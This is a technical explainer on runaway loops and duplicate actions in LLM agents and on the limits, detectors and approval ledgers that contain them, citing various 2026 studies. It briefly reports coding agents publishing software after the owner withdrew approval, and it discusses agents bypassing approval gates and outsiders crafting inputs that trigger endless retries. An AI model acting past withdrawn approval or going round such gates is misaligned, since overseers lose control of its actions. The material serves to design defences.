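When the model outputs a web search call, the label is "tool_calls", so the program extends the conversation and returns to the top of the outer loop, where it queries the model again. The loop ends if the model then writes an ordinary answer, because the label changes. Another search call continues the loop with a longer and more expensive conversation. The function has no limit on rounds or time.

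The "break" exits only the inner loop, which goes through the tool calls, so the outer loop can keep running. If the model calls some other tool first, the program adds nothing to the conversation and the label stays unchanged, so the program sends the model exactly the same text again. The model may well repeat the same call.

Hou and colleagues wrote IAL-Scan, a program that searches source code for such loops without running the code. It translates code for eight agent frameworks (ready-made software for building agents) into a common form, because a framework's settings can create a loop that doesn't look like one in the code. It then maps the program as a network of steps and looks for groups of steps that lead back to themselves. For each group, it checks whether the loop reaches something costly and whether a limit covers the whole loop. For instance, limiting a helper agent to five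 turns doesn't limit an outer loop that keeps calling the helper until a checker accepts its work.

IAL-Scan searched 6,549 Python projects on GitHub and found 340 candidate loops in 264 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then filtered out those that looked harmless, which left 74 reports. Two of the researchers read the code behind each report, and the team confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects:

| Type of loop | Confirmed cases |
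|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 |
| Tool calls without a limit | 16 |
| Chats between agents without a turn limit | 14 |
| Workflow steps that lead back to each other | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the program | 7 |
| Delegation or evaluation that restarts an agent | 5 |

Some of these mistakes are easy to make. A project called LiteRAG asks a model for a plan and, if it can't parse the answer, discards the error and asks again. When an assistant published by NVIDIA gets an empty answer, it adds "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again. Both work only if the model eventually produces something usable.

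The paper gives IAL-Scan a precision of 91.9%, which is 68 divided by 74. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, whereas recall is the share of existing loops that a tool finds:

precision = correct reports / (correct reports + false alarms)

recall = correct reports / (correct reports + missed loops)

The formula for precision leaves out missed loops, so a tool that reported one obvious loop and missed a thousand would have a precision of 100%.

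The researchers found seven missed loops, but they looked only in the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, and only in places that two rival methods had flagged. Nobody checked the other 6,285 projects by hand. The filter also loses real loops. In two repeat runs on the same candidates, it kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 real loops. The count of 47 affected projects, about 0.7% of those searched, is therefore a minimum.

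Of the 68 loops, 65 could run up a large model bill, and five could use up an outside service's request allowance. The paper has no impact category for repeated payments or messages, so it is better evidence about cost than about duplicate actions. Outsiders can also cause such a loop, for example by submitting a document or support ticket written to trigger an error every time the agent retries.

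### Models that repeat a step

A program without a limit does harm only when something keeps the loop going, often the model's choice of the next step. Cemri and colleagues called this "step repetition" in MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes MAST as a list of 14 failure modes drawn from recorded runs.

Later work with the same taxonomy found that repetition is a poor sign of failure. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, labelled 310 runs in which an agent investigated faults in computer systems. Step repetition appeared in over 90% of the successful runs with Kimi-K2, an open model. For Google's Gemini-3-Flash, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found it in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Engineers also check the same measurement several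 times after applying a fix, and Sebin and colleagues suggest that Gemini sometimes failed because it didn't repeat its checks enough. But these jobs consist largely of reading data, which is less harmful to repeat than an action such as a payment.

Other problems were more closely tied to failure. Kimi-K2 often failed to recognise when a task was finished, and either stopped too early or carried on indefinitely. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, lost track of the earlier conversation in 24% of its runs, compared with 7% for Kimi-K2 and none for Gemini-3-Flash. If an agent loses its record of a payment, it may request the payment again.

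An agent can be stuck in a loop even when its tool calls differ each time. In roughly a quarter of Kimi-K2's failed runs, the agent abandoned the fault it was investigating, often after a minor tool error, and began debugging its own scripts, making no progress on the original task.

Research on why models repeat text may help explain why agents repeat steps. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave competition maths problems to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They counted an answer as looping if the same sequence of 30 text units appeared at least 20 times. With randomness turned off, the small model OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped in 30% of its answers. QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained on, looped in only 4%. Harder problems also led to more loops, with the small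 model looping in 51% of its answers to harder problems and 13% of its answers to easier ones.

Their explanation is that going back is easier to learn than going forward. Suppose that at some point in a problem, the training examples take the right next step 70% of the time and return to an earlier step 30% of the time. The right next step depends on the problem and is one of *n* possibilities, but the model can't tell which one applies. The best it can do is spread the 70% evenly over all of them. In general, if *p* is the share of examples that go back, the model gives

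- going back a probability of *p*
- each possible next step a probability of (1 − *p*)/*n*

If the training examples go back with probability *p* = 0.3 and otherwise take one of *n* = 5 equally likely forward steps, each forward step has a probability of 14%. A model that always takes the most likely step will therefore go back every time, even though its training examples usually went forward. This happens whenever *n* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*, so three forward steps are enough when *p* = 0.3. Pipis and colleagues trained small models on an artificial puzzle with these proportions, and the models looped when randomness was low.

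Another proposed explanation is that a model makes the same mistake whenever it reaches a similar point. In one problem about divisibility by 22, OpenThinker-3 reached a contradiction, started again, and repeated the same mistake and contradiction several times. Repetition also reinforces itself, because a model becomes more confident in repeating text the more often it has already done so.

An agent with a stuck payment may be in a similar position, because sending the payment again is easier than working out why the bank returned an error. The harness also adds every attempt to the prompt, which fills with copies of the request. This is only an analogy, since the experiments measured repeated text, not repeated tool calls.

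*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 700 problems chosen to cause loops, such as long divisions and logic puzzles. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5% to 7% of them, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model, looped on 62%. The Claude and Gemini models never looped on two ordinary sets of difficult questions, which suggests that a model can avoid loops on ordinary tests and still loop on an unusual task. All of these models date from 2025, so the rates may be lower today.

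The researchers also found that just before a loop, the model reaches an impasse and then produces more and more sentences that begin with words such as "But" or "Wait". These sentences repeat the same meaning in different words. Exact repetition comes later, so a detector that compares wording will react late.

The two studies disagree about whether larger models loop less. Pipis and colleagues found that they do, with loop rates of 76% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 37% for a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Duan and colleagues found no significant link. Their rates for that family fall with size, from 62% to 56% to 50%, but those for the newer Qwen3 models stay between 27% and 31%. A larger model may therefore help in some families, but it isn't a dependable remedy.

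Adding randomness reduced loops in both studies but did not fully solve the problem. Duan and colleagues still saw repeated digits at a high randomness setting. In Pipis and colleagues' experiments, the small models stopped looping but still wrote much longer answers than the model that had taught them.

### Agents that trigger each other

Two agents can form a loop even when neither is stuck on its own. Suppose the supplier's agent asks the accounts agent to confirm the $1,200 invoice. The accounts agent asks for a delivery number, the supplier's agent asks which delivery it means, and the accounts agent asks for the invoice again. Each agent is answering a new message, as it should, but the invoice remains unpaid.

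Microsoft's AutoGen framework can end a chat between agents after a maximum number of turns or when a message passes a test, such as containing a closing phrase. The maximum works whatever the agents write, but the closing phrase works only if a model produces it. Two agents may keep thanking each other instead, and the 14 unlimited chats that IAL-Scan found could run on in this way.

Sebin and colleagues found plenty of step repetition in runs by a single agent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which studies agents that work for different people, therefore seems too broad in claiming that step repetition doesn't arise when each agent holds its own context. Separate contexts also make a shared loop harder to notice. If the supplier's agent runs on the supplier's computers, the accounts department's log contains only half of the cycle.

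One remedy is to attach a counter to each message or job, raise it whenever one automated step triggers another, and stop the chain at a set limit. Bubble, a platform for building web applications, describes such a counter for ordinary workflows in *Infinite recursion protection*, with a default limit of 10. In its example, one workflow creates an item and schedules a second workflow, which schedules the first again. The chain stops at a depth of 10, after creating five items. If each item were a payment of the $1,200 invoice, the supplier would receive $6,000.

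The counter measures how long a chain is but not how many branches it has. Bubble gives another example in which a single workflow schedules 1,000 others. All of them are at depth 1, so all 1,000 run. With agents that start helpers, both dimensions can grow together. If each agent starts *b* helpers, down to a depth of *D*, the total number of agents is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᴰ.

With three helpers each and a depth of 10, that comes to 88,573. A depth limit therefore needs a second limit on the total.

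### Turn limits

The simplest way to stop a loop is to count rounds and end the run when the count gets too high. Common frameworks do this by default, though they count different things:

| Framework | What it counts | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns | 10 (version 0.6.0) |
| LangGraph | "Super-steps", which may contain several parallel steps | 25 |
| Bernstein | Turns | Varies with the task |

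OpenAI's software raises an error if a run exceeds the maximum number of turns, according to *Running agents*. The default maximum is 10 according to Tessl's *Core agents*, a third-party copy of the documentation, but it may have changed since that version. LangChain's LangGraph also raises an error at its limit. Bernstein, a lesser-known program, allows more turns for complex tasks and faster models unless the developer sets an exact number (*Explicit max_turns on task create*).

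A turn limit reliably ends a loop within one run, but it doesn't limit the harm each turn can do. A limit of 50 turns still allows 50 payments, and more if the model requests several in one turn. In LangGraph, one super-step can start a separate worker for every item on a list, so 25 super-steps may contain hundreds of actions.

Lowering the limit can interrupt valid work. Li's longest jobs needed about ten writes, plus the reads in between, so a limit of 10 turns could stop an agent partway through one. LangChain acknowledges that complex programs can reach the default limit without a fault. It advises developers to check for an infinite loop if they didn't expect many rounds, and otherwise to raise the limit, with 1,000 as the example. A developer in a hurry may raise the limit without checking. One of LangChain's Python packages rejects limits below 25, because they would break valid runs,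 and uses another setting instead, so a developer who asked for a limit of five would get a higher one.

The error at the limit ends the run but doesn't undo any actions or record which ones took effect. If a scheduler then restarts the job, the count begins again at zero. With a limit of 50, the original run and three restarts could make up to 200 payments in total, unless an action ledger carries over from one run to the next.

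*When Agents Do Not Stop* recommends that frameworks apply a default limit wherever a loop can arise, and that the limit cover everything the loop calls. It also advises developers to set separate limits on retries, running time and conversation length, and never to rely on the model to stop by itself.

### Limits on spending and speed

A spending limit ends a run when its model costs reach a set amount. It works well against loops that only reread files, where the main harm is the bill. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 documented agent incidents that includes exhausted budgets, runaway loops and unlimited retries.

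A model budget does little to limit payments because requesting a payment costs so little. If a turn costs five cents, a budget of $10 allows 200 turns, enough for the agent to pay the supplier $240,000. The company needs a separate limit on the money leaving its account. With a cap of $5,000 a day for each supplier, the agent could pay the invoice four times before the bank refused the fifth attempt. Three of those payments would still be duplicates, and the cap would also block a genuine invoice for $6,000.

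A rate limit restricts the number of actions in a given period, which gives people time to notice a loop if somebody is watching. An agent limited to one payment a minute can still make 840 payments between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., totalling just over $1 million. A rate limit also does not stop slow repetition, such as a weekly reminder that continues after the customer has paid.

The effect of a limit also depends on what the program does when the agent reaches it. If the program returns an error, the model may respond to the error by trying again, and if it queues the extra requests, they may all go out later. Rejecting the request and ending the run avoids both problems.

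### Loop detectors

Limits on turns, money and speed react only to totals. A loop detector looks for repetition, so it can act earlier. The simplest kind counts identical calls in a row and stops the agent after a set number, such as three. It would catch an agent that requests the same payment over and over, but not one that checks the list of payments between requests, because no two calls in a row are then the same.

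Calling the payment request A and the check B, the sequence is A, B, A, B. To find such a cycle, the detector compares each call with the one two places earlier. For a cycle of three calls, it compares each with the one three places earlier, and so on. It also has to let useful polling continue. A detector can do both by comparing the call together with its result:

```
rounds = 3       # identical rounds before stopping
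longest = 4      # longest cycle to look for
history = empty list

after each tool call:
    add (tool, arguments, result) to history
    for period = 1 to longest:
        n = rounds × period
        if history has at least n entries:
            recent = the last n entries
            if recent[i] = recent[i − period]
                    for every i from period + 1 to n:
                stop the agent
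```

Here is what it does with a stuck payment and with a deployment that proceeds normally:

| Call | Stuck payment | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay invoice: timeout | Check status: queued |
| 2 | List payments: none | Check status: queued |
| 3 | Pay invoice: timeout | Check status: running |
| 4 | List payments: none | Check status: running |
| 5 | Pay invoice: timeout | Check status: succeeded |
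| 6 | List payments: none | No further call |
| Outcome | The detector stops the agent | The agent finishes |

After the sixth call in the payment run, the last six entries are the same pair three times, so the detector stops the agent. In the deployment run, no result appears three times in a row. A counter that ignored results would have stopped the agent at its third status check.

By the time the detector acts on the stuck payment, the agent has sent three requests. If the bank executes all of them, the company has paid $3,600. Setting "rounds" to 2 would stop the agent after two requests, which still allows one duplicate. A detector that runs after each call can't prevent the first duplicate, because it can only detect a repeat that has already happened. To prevent it, the program has to check each payment against earlier ones before sending it.

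The detector also misses a repeated action when the agent rewords it, just as rewording changes a key computed from the request. In both cases, the fix is to ignore free text but keep the invoice number.

A loop detector that compares results would stop an agent whose payments all time out but miss one whose payments all go through. The bank normally gives each successful payment a new confirmation number, so the detector treats each extra payment as progress. Timestamps cause the same problem for polling, since a deployment that has hung for an hour can return a slightly different status message at every check. The detector should compare only the fields that show progress for reads and ignore the result for writes.

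Polling can also trigger a false alarm. If the agent checks every ten seconds, a healthy deployment that stays in the "running" state for half a minute produces three identical results. A time limit, such as ten minutes without any change, suits this case better than a count of identical results.

None of these comparisons would catch an agent that keeps debugging its own scripts with new commands. Duan and colleagues try to detect such impasses earlier, from the numbers inside the model. They use a method called CUSUM, which adds up small warning signs until the total is too large to be chance. In its usual form, each new sentence *t* gets a score *x*ₜ for how far the model's internal state has shifted, and the running total is

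*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*).

The allowance *k* keeps ordinary variation from adding up, and the alarm goes off when *S*ₜ passes a threshold. In the experiments, the alarm could go off before the model started repeating sentences in a loop. But it needs access to the model's internal state, which companies that rent a model over the internet normally don't have. It also monitors the model's reasoning rather than the bank account.

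### Retry budgets and circuit breakers

Some loops consist of automatic retries that never appear in the model's prompt. A retry budget limits these by setting a total number of retries that several parts of a system share. In the earlier example with 27 requests for one invoice, if the model, the harness and the network client shared a budget of two retries, the bank would receive at most three requests.

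The retry budget has this effect only if it is set for each invoice. Engineers can also set one for a whole service, such as limiting retries to 10% of traffic, which helps against retry storms. But a system that sends 10,000 payments a day could then make about 1,000 retries, and all of them could go to the same supplier. Even a budget of one retry per invoice allows one duplicate payment.

A circuit breaker stops requests to a service that keeps failing. After five failures in a row, for example, the program rejects further requests to the bank without sending them. Some time later it lets one through as a test and resumes normal work if that request succeeds. *Maat* (2026), a design for supervising groups of agents, lists circuit breaking as its answer to runs that end too early or behave abnormally, though this is a conceptual match and not a test result.

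A circuit breaker would help with the stuck payment because it stops further requests after repeated timeouts. But the five failed requests may all still be in the bank's queue. If the breaker's test request is a payment, it may add another duplicate, so a read request, such as listing recent payments, is safer. The breaker also won't stop a loop in which every payment succeeds, because it only counts failures.

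### Taking the decision away from the model

Sebin and colleagues recommend putting loop control outside the model, either with explicit stop conditions and detectors or with a finite state machine. A state machine lists the stages a job can be in and the moves allowed between them. For the invoice, the stages might be "unpaid", "sent", "confirmed" and "unknown". The program sends the payment only when the invoice moves from "unpaid" to "sent". The invoice can't move back to "unpaid" without proof that the payment failed, so the program won't pay twice even if the model requests the payment 50 times.

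In earlier work, better prompts reportedly improved the performance of agent systems by at most about 15.6%, while structural changes, such as a stricter state machine or an extra agent that summarises progress, improved it by up to 53%. These figures come from separate publications and measure completed tasks, not duplicates, so they only indirectly support using a state machine for payments.

A state machine suits jobs whose stages are known in advance, such as paying an invoice. After a timeout, the invoice moves to an "unknown" state, in which the agent can neither pay again nor finish the job. Someone with access to the bank's records has to decide what happens next.

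## How can one approval be made to authorise exactly one action?

Suppose the accounts agent needs a reviewer's approval for each payment. The reviewer approves the $1,200 payment for the supplier's invoice. The harness sends the payment, the request times out, and the harness sends it again. It doesn't request a second approval because the payment already has one. If the bank carries out both requests, the supplier gets $2,400, although the reviewer approved only $1,200.

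The gate paused the payment, and the reviewer was right to approve it. But the approval remained valid after the payment was sent, so it also covered the second request.

### What the click covers

How many payments one approval allows depends on what the harness records. OpenAI's *human in the loop* documentation for its agent software says a program can approve one pending call or add the "alwaysApprove" setting, which keeps the same tool approved for the rest of the run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask people for permission, found approval prompts in 15 production systems, most of which ask about each command or call. It also found broader grants, such as session-wide permissions in Copilot CLI and an "always allow" option in Claude Code.

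Broad grants make sense for harmless commands such as test runs, which are tedious to approve one by one. But choosing "always allow" for a payment tool lets the agent pay any amount to any supplier, any number of times.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, set a stricter standard. An approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval itself, and only if the approval "commits to exactly the action that executes". An approval that names the supplier, the amount and the invoice prevents the agent from changing $1,200 to $12,000 after the click. It doesn't prevent a repeat, because a second payment has exactly the content that the reviewer approved. The approval also needs a count:

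| What the click approves | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|
| The payment tool, for the rest of the run | Make any payments, any number of times |
| $1,200 to supplier 17 for invoice 1042 | Make this payment any number of times |
| $1,200 to supplier 17 for invoice 1042, once | Make this payment once |

### Why a single-use token isn't enough

One way to limit an approval to one action is a single-use token, a code that the harness issues after the user approves and accepts only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. In its example, a user approves a $500 transfer, the transfer succeeds, and the bank's confirmation gets lost. The agent asks for the transfer again. The program that issues tokens has a record of the old token but not of the user's decision behind it, so it issues a new one. The agent then makes a second $500 transfer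 without reusing a token.

The researchers tested how often agents ask again by giving three families of models 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of unclear outcome. The agents proposed an equivalent action in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a handover or restart. An issuer that tracked only tokens granted a new token every time. These figures count requests, not completed duplicates, so they aren't comparable with Li's duplicate rates. They show that an approval system will regularly receive a second request for something a person has already approved.

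The paper's remedy, CapLease, records the decision instead of the token. It identifies an authorisation by the action, the user's confirmation and *b*, the number of times the action may happen. The ledger allows only one record for each combination of action and confirmation, so a second request gets the existing record and no new permission. Each permitted use then moves from "issued" to "prepared" to "committed". The move to "prepared" is a single atomic operation, so if two workers try to use the same approval at once, only one succeeds. This gives

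side effects ≤ uses prepared ≤ uses issued ≤ *b*.

The ledger is enough to guarantee the two inequalities on the right. The one on the left also requires the service to honour an idempotency key, because a worker may have to resend a prepared action after a crash.

The guarantee also assumes that CapLease can recognise a reworded request as the same action. Xu and colleagues tested this on 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs with different effects. With rules written for each tool, CapLease missed 0.9% of the equivalent pairs, down from 13.9%, and never treated two different actions as the same. A version that kept the same records on a server and sent the worker only a reference to them prevented repeats just as well, so the protection comes from the durable record and depends little on the form of the token.

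### Claiming the approval before sending

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, add a check on what the action actually changed. Their system, EffectMatch, compares the approved changes with the real ones. In their example, an agent changes the status of invoice 4711 in a database from "pending" to "paid":

1. The application lists the changes it approves, with the target (invoice 4711), the old and new values, and how many times each change may occur.
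2. EffectMatch ties this list to the current state of the task, the version of the agent's plan, an expiry time and one occurrence of the action.
3. A worker claims that occurrence in a single atomic operation before it does anything with a side effect. Any other worker or retry then finds the approval spent.
4. The worker makes the change in a database transaction that it holds open, and EffectMatch collects every resulting write.
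5. If the writes match the list and a last check of the conditions succeeds, EffectMatch makes them permanent. Otherwise it cancels them.
6. EffectMatch saves the decision, and later workers read it before they start any step that depends on this one.

The order of steps 3 and 4 limits the approval to one use. If the worker claimed the approval only after making a payment, a crash between the two steps could lead to a second payment, as it can in a workflow engine. The claim has to be atomic for the same reason that reserving an idempotency key does.

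Tying the approval to the current state prevents duplicates that a single-use approval would allow. Suppose a colleague pays the supplier by hand while the agent's request is waiting for review. The agent could then pay the same invoice again, even though it uses its approval only once. If the approval is valid only while the invoice is unpaid, the agent's payment fails.

Approvals that stay valid after the facts behind them change are a known fault in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 published security faults, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them the approval didn't cover what the agent executed, and in 5 it stayed valid after a change, such as a rewritten script. In one experiment, coding agents tried to publish software after the owner had withdrawn approval. A service that checked only the software's version accepted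 all twelve releases to production, while one that checked the approval at the moment of the write accepted none. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the service uses up a short-lived, single-use grant in the same atomic operation as the write, which leaves no gap between the check and the action. A bank would have to build this into its own system.

In the most direct test of single use in EffectMatch, Zhang and colleagues replayed an action 20 times under an approval that a worker had already used. EffectMatch rejected all 20 attempts. When they removed the single-use check, all 20 produced a duplicate. This shows that the mechanism works, but a single constructed case is little evidence of how often it would be needed.

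They also ran 206 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks three times each, with and without deliberate faults. They compared EffectMatch with ordinary execution and with a program that cancels everything if a tool reports an error:

| Out of 618 runs | Ordinary execution | Cancel on error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results saved when there was no fault | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Wrong results saved after a missing write | 354 | 138 | 0 |
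| Wrong results saved after a duplicate write | 138 | 138 | 0 |

Cancelling on an error stopped none of the harmful duplicates, because a repeated write that succeeds produces no error. In the other 480 runs with a duplicate write, the repeat left the final result unchanged, as when a program twice marks the same invoice as paid. These tests compared the data before and after, so EffectMatch could accept such repeats. For emails, it would have to count each write separately.

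The perfect scores are less impressive because the approved result for each of the 206 tasks came from an earlier correct run of the same task. For twelve tasks, the researchers instead worked out the approved result from the request and the business rules before the agent acted, and EffectMatch still rejected all 117 wrong results. But someone has to write such rules for every type of action, because clicking "approve" doesn't specify which database changes are permitted.

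EffectMatch can hold a database change open for inspection, but few banks or mail services offer anything similar. With an outside service, EffectMatch controls the request and checks the result afterwards. If it finds an unapproved payment, it can block the steps that depend on that payment, but the money has already gone.

### Approvals in a ledger

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, store each approval in a ledger together with the evidence the reviewer saw. A separate program, the commit adapter, holds the only credential for the final action, so the agent can't bypass the gate by calling the service itself. Before it acts, the adapter checks four conditions:

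- The path that the job followed includes the required approval.
- The decision falls under the policy version and ledger state that the system fixed when the transaction began.
- The content about to go out is identical to the content in the approval record.
- Any reused or automatic decision meets the conditions for reuse or automation.

If the agent changed the amount after the click, the payment would fail the content check. But none of the four conditions checks how many times the bank executes the payment. To prevent duplicate payments, the design relies on a rule that the adapter may use a decision only once per transaction, and on an idempotency key computed from the approval record. The key stays the same on every retry.

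An earlier decision can cover a later request only if a new record links back to it. The policy must be the same, the two requests must match after normalisation, and the earlier reviewer must still have the authority to approve. The new record can't be the basis for further reuse. These rules are much stricter than "always allow", and they leave a record of why each action went ahead.

For payments, though, reuse could bring back the original problem. If the model asks to pay the invoice again in a new transaction, the request may match the earlier one closely enough for reuse. The system then writes a new record, which produces a new key, so the bank has no reason to recognise the second payment as a repeat. CapLease would instead return the old record if the request came with the same confirmation. A company using guarded commits should probably turn reuse off for payments or make the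 matching check fail once the invoice has been paid.

The evidence for the design comes from replaying 271,035 records of past work, consisting of 33,056 code changes by agents, 236,532 translations and 1,447 records of writing assistance. Reusing decisions for matching requests would have avoided 0.9% of the code reviews, 16.8% of the translation reviews and 72% of the decisions about writing suggestions. In the writing data, the reused decision differed from the person's actual decision in about 38% of the avoided reviews. The matching rule compared the preceding text and the prompt template but not the suggestion, which may explain much of the disagreement. Similarly, a matching rule for payments that left out the invoice number could reuse one invoice's approval for another.

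Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't compare their design with an approval system in actual use, and the public data contained no proof of the reviewers' authority. None of the three sets of records involves payments or includes a count of duplicates. The replay shows that such approval records can be built from ordinary work data, but not how many repeated actions the design would prevent.

### Resuming after the click

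A review can take hours, so the program usually saves its progress and stops until the reviewer answers. Resuming can repeat actions. According to LangChain's current documentation, a LangGraph program restarts the whole step that asked for approval instead of continuing from the line where it paused, so any code in that step before the request runs again.

Suppose a single step emails the supplier that a payment is on its way, asks the reviewer for approval, and then pays. When the reviewer approves, the step restarts from the beginning and sends the email again before paying. The supplier gets two emails and one payment, although nothing timed out and the reviewer approved only once.

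Asking repeatedly within one step is worse. LangChain warns against a loop that keeps asking until the reviewer gives a valid answer, because each resumption replays all the earlier rounds. After *n* answers, the number of replayed rounds is

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

If each round notifies the finance team before asking the reviewer, and the reviewer gives three invalid answers and then a valid one, the team gets 14 notifications, of which four are intended and ten are replays.

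LangChain advises developers to put side effects after the approval, or in a separate step, and to make any that come before it safe to repeat. Setu, a developer on the company's forum, complained in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* that splitting steps this way "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime". Setu had found an internal marker that shows when a step is resuming, but it also switches on when the program retries a step after an error, so it can't reliably distinguish the two. Splitting the step is worth the small effort to avoid sending a second email. OpenAI's documentation, by contrast, describes a run that continues from the point of interruption.

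Even when the payment comes after the approval, a retry can still repeat the payment if the step fails after paying, as with Temporal's engine. LangChain recommends making operations idempotent or checking the outside system for duplicates, and rereading prices, stock and policies after a long wait.

When a company keeps approvals in separate purchasing software, the documentation advises submitting the job once, saving its identifier, and looking up its status after each pause. If the approval is still pending, the program should pause again rather than submit a new job.

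### After a crash, a spent approval or a keyed retry

If the harness crashes after claiming the approval and starting to send the payment, the ledger will show that the approval has been used, but not whether the supplier received the money. When the harness restarts, it can either leave the approval marked as used and stop, or resend the same request with its original key.

*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about what agents may do, marks a permit as used before the tool runs, and the permit stays used even if the tool fails. An identical call later needs a new approval. EffectMatch also does not resend automatically under a used approval, but CapLease and guarded commits allow a retry with the stored key.

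A spent approval never leads to a second payment, but it may leave the supplier unpaid until somebody investigates. It can also hold up the next step when the work has succeeded. In one of EffectMatch's recovery tests, the researchers stopped the program after it had saved its result but before it had recorded its decision. The result was correct in all 90 runs, but EffectMatch blocked the next step every time.

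A keyed retry finishes the job without human help if the service honours the key. Xu and colleagues stopped and restarted CapLease in 12,000 tests and found no duplicates when the service honoured keys. When the service ignored them, duplicates appeared even though the ledger worked correctly.

A keyed retry is therefore the better choice for a payment if the bank accepts keys and keeps them long enough. The other approach is better for an email service that ignores keys, because a missing email is easier to correct than a duplicate. The company has to decide this for each tool, since not all services accept keys.

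If the approval stays marked as used, a person usually has to decide what happens next, which can lead to a duplicate. If the harness simply shows the $1,200 payment again, the reviewer may assume that the first attempt failed and approve it. The system will treat this as a new decision. In CapLease, a new confirmation creates a new record with a new key, so the bank may pay a second time, with a valid approval for each payment. To avoid this, the harness can tell the reviewer that the outcome of an earlier attempt is unknown. If the reviewer wants to complete the original payment, the harness should resend the original request with its original key.

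## How should an approval gate handle repeated requests?

An ordinary approval card shows a single request, so the reviewer of a repeated payment may not know that there was an earlier one. A gate could instead recognise the repeat, hold it, and show the reviewer both requests as one case. The argument for this approach, deduplicating approvals, has four premises:

1. Agents repeat actions by accident.
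2. Each repeat looks valid on its own.
3. Only a component that remembers earlier requests can recognise a repeat.
4. Pausing a repeat costs less than a duplicate.

### Are the premises true?

There is good evidence that requests are repeated by accident. Li concludes that if a request is still pending, or the network has delivered it twice, a model can at best decline to act. Agent frameworks also cause repeats. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks with small programs that contained no language model. Depending on the framework, a resumed step repeated an action, a cancelled tool still finished its work, or an action took effect after the framework had reported a timeout.

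A company needs both idempotency keys and an approval gate, because each can catch duplicates that the other misses. Where the bank accepts keys and the harness assigns them properly, a key is better than a gate because nobody has to review anything. But many services don't accept keys, and a bank's key doesn't cover a card payment. The gate misses duplicates created when the network client resends a payment that has already passed the gate, because the second copy never reaches it.

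*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that approves a $4,800 claims payout under a rule that permits payouts below $5,000 without senior review. If the agent requested this payout twice, each request would satisfy the rule, although together they total $9,600. The paper proposes a controller that rebuilds the case from a log of earlier events before it allows the payment.

A company could instead make each approval valid only while the invoice is unpaid, as EffectMatch does. This works if the accounts are up to date. But if the first payment is still in the bank's queue when the second request arrives, the invoice counts as unpaid and both requests can pass.

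The third premise is nearly true by definition, but the memory needn't be in the gate. The model has the conversation in its prompt, the bank has its own records, and the reviewer may remember the earlier request. But a second agent has a different prompt, the bank has no record of card payments, and the next reviewer may be a colleague on another shift. The gate's advantage is that requests from every agent and for every tool can pass through it, provided developers don't leave a tool out. Khan shows how to enforce this by having the operating system block a tool's access to every network address except the gate's.

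The claim about costs is the weakest of the four. A supplier can usually wait an hour for a payment, but a customer locked out of an account may not be able to wait that long. Some of the delay is avoidable, because a hold doesn't have to stop the agent. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the agent receives an identifier for the pending approval and can work on other tasks in the meantime.

Suppose each hold costs *H* in delay and reviewer time, each duplicate costs *D*, and a share *p* of holds catch a real duplicate. Holding repeats is worthwhile if

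*pD* > *H*.

*D* is often less than the payment, because the supplier may refund it. Whether the premise is true therefore depends on the action and on how often the gate is right.

### Pending, executed and refused requests

What the gate should do with a repeat depends on what happened to the earlier request.

If the earlier request is still waiting for review, the gate can merge the repeat into the same card and show a count. SafeAI's *Approval Workflows*, the documentation for a toolkit for controlling agents, describes merging identical requests that arrive within a deduplication window, five minutes by default. Airlock, another approval tool, can bundle the requests an agent makes over a period such as ten seconds into one message, but each request keeps its own approval code. The reviewer gets fewer messages but can still approve the same payment twice.

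If the action has already happened, the gate can hold the repeat and ask a person to approve it. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a security gate that uses an "effect ledger" for this purpose. When an agent repeats an action that crosses a protected boundary, AGATE requires a new approval even if an existing one still covers the request. This precaution is useful because approvals last 30 minutes and allow three uses by default, so the original approval could otherwise cover the repeat. If nobody is available to approve the repeat, AGATE denies it and saves it for an operator to review. The experiments mainly cover attacks, usability and reconstructing events, so they don't show how many accidental repeats the ledger would catch.

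Jiang, Pan and Wu (2026), in *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows*, use a stricter default. They study programs that a model writes and then repairs after a failure. In one example, a program generates paid images in a loop, and the repair extends the loop from three rounds to six without changing the prompt, so the program would pay for three more images. Their ledger detects that the program has already paid for this content at the same point in the code. By default, it blocks the repeated call if the call has a side effect and only warns if the call is read-only. A program can declare that it needs another version of the image.

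Khan's gate, SoundGate, automatically refuses a repeat of an action it has already released. This is reasonable because SoundGate recognizes repeats by a stable identifier for each action, which the developer normally supplies. A gate that has to infer from the content whether two requests are the same will sometimes be wrong, so it should refer possible repeats to a person.

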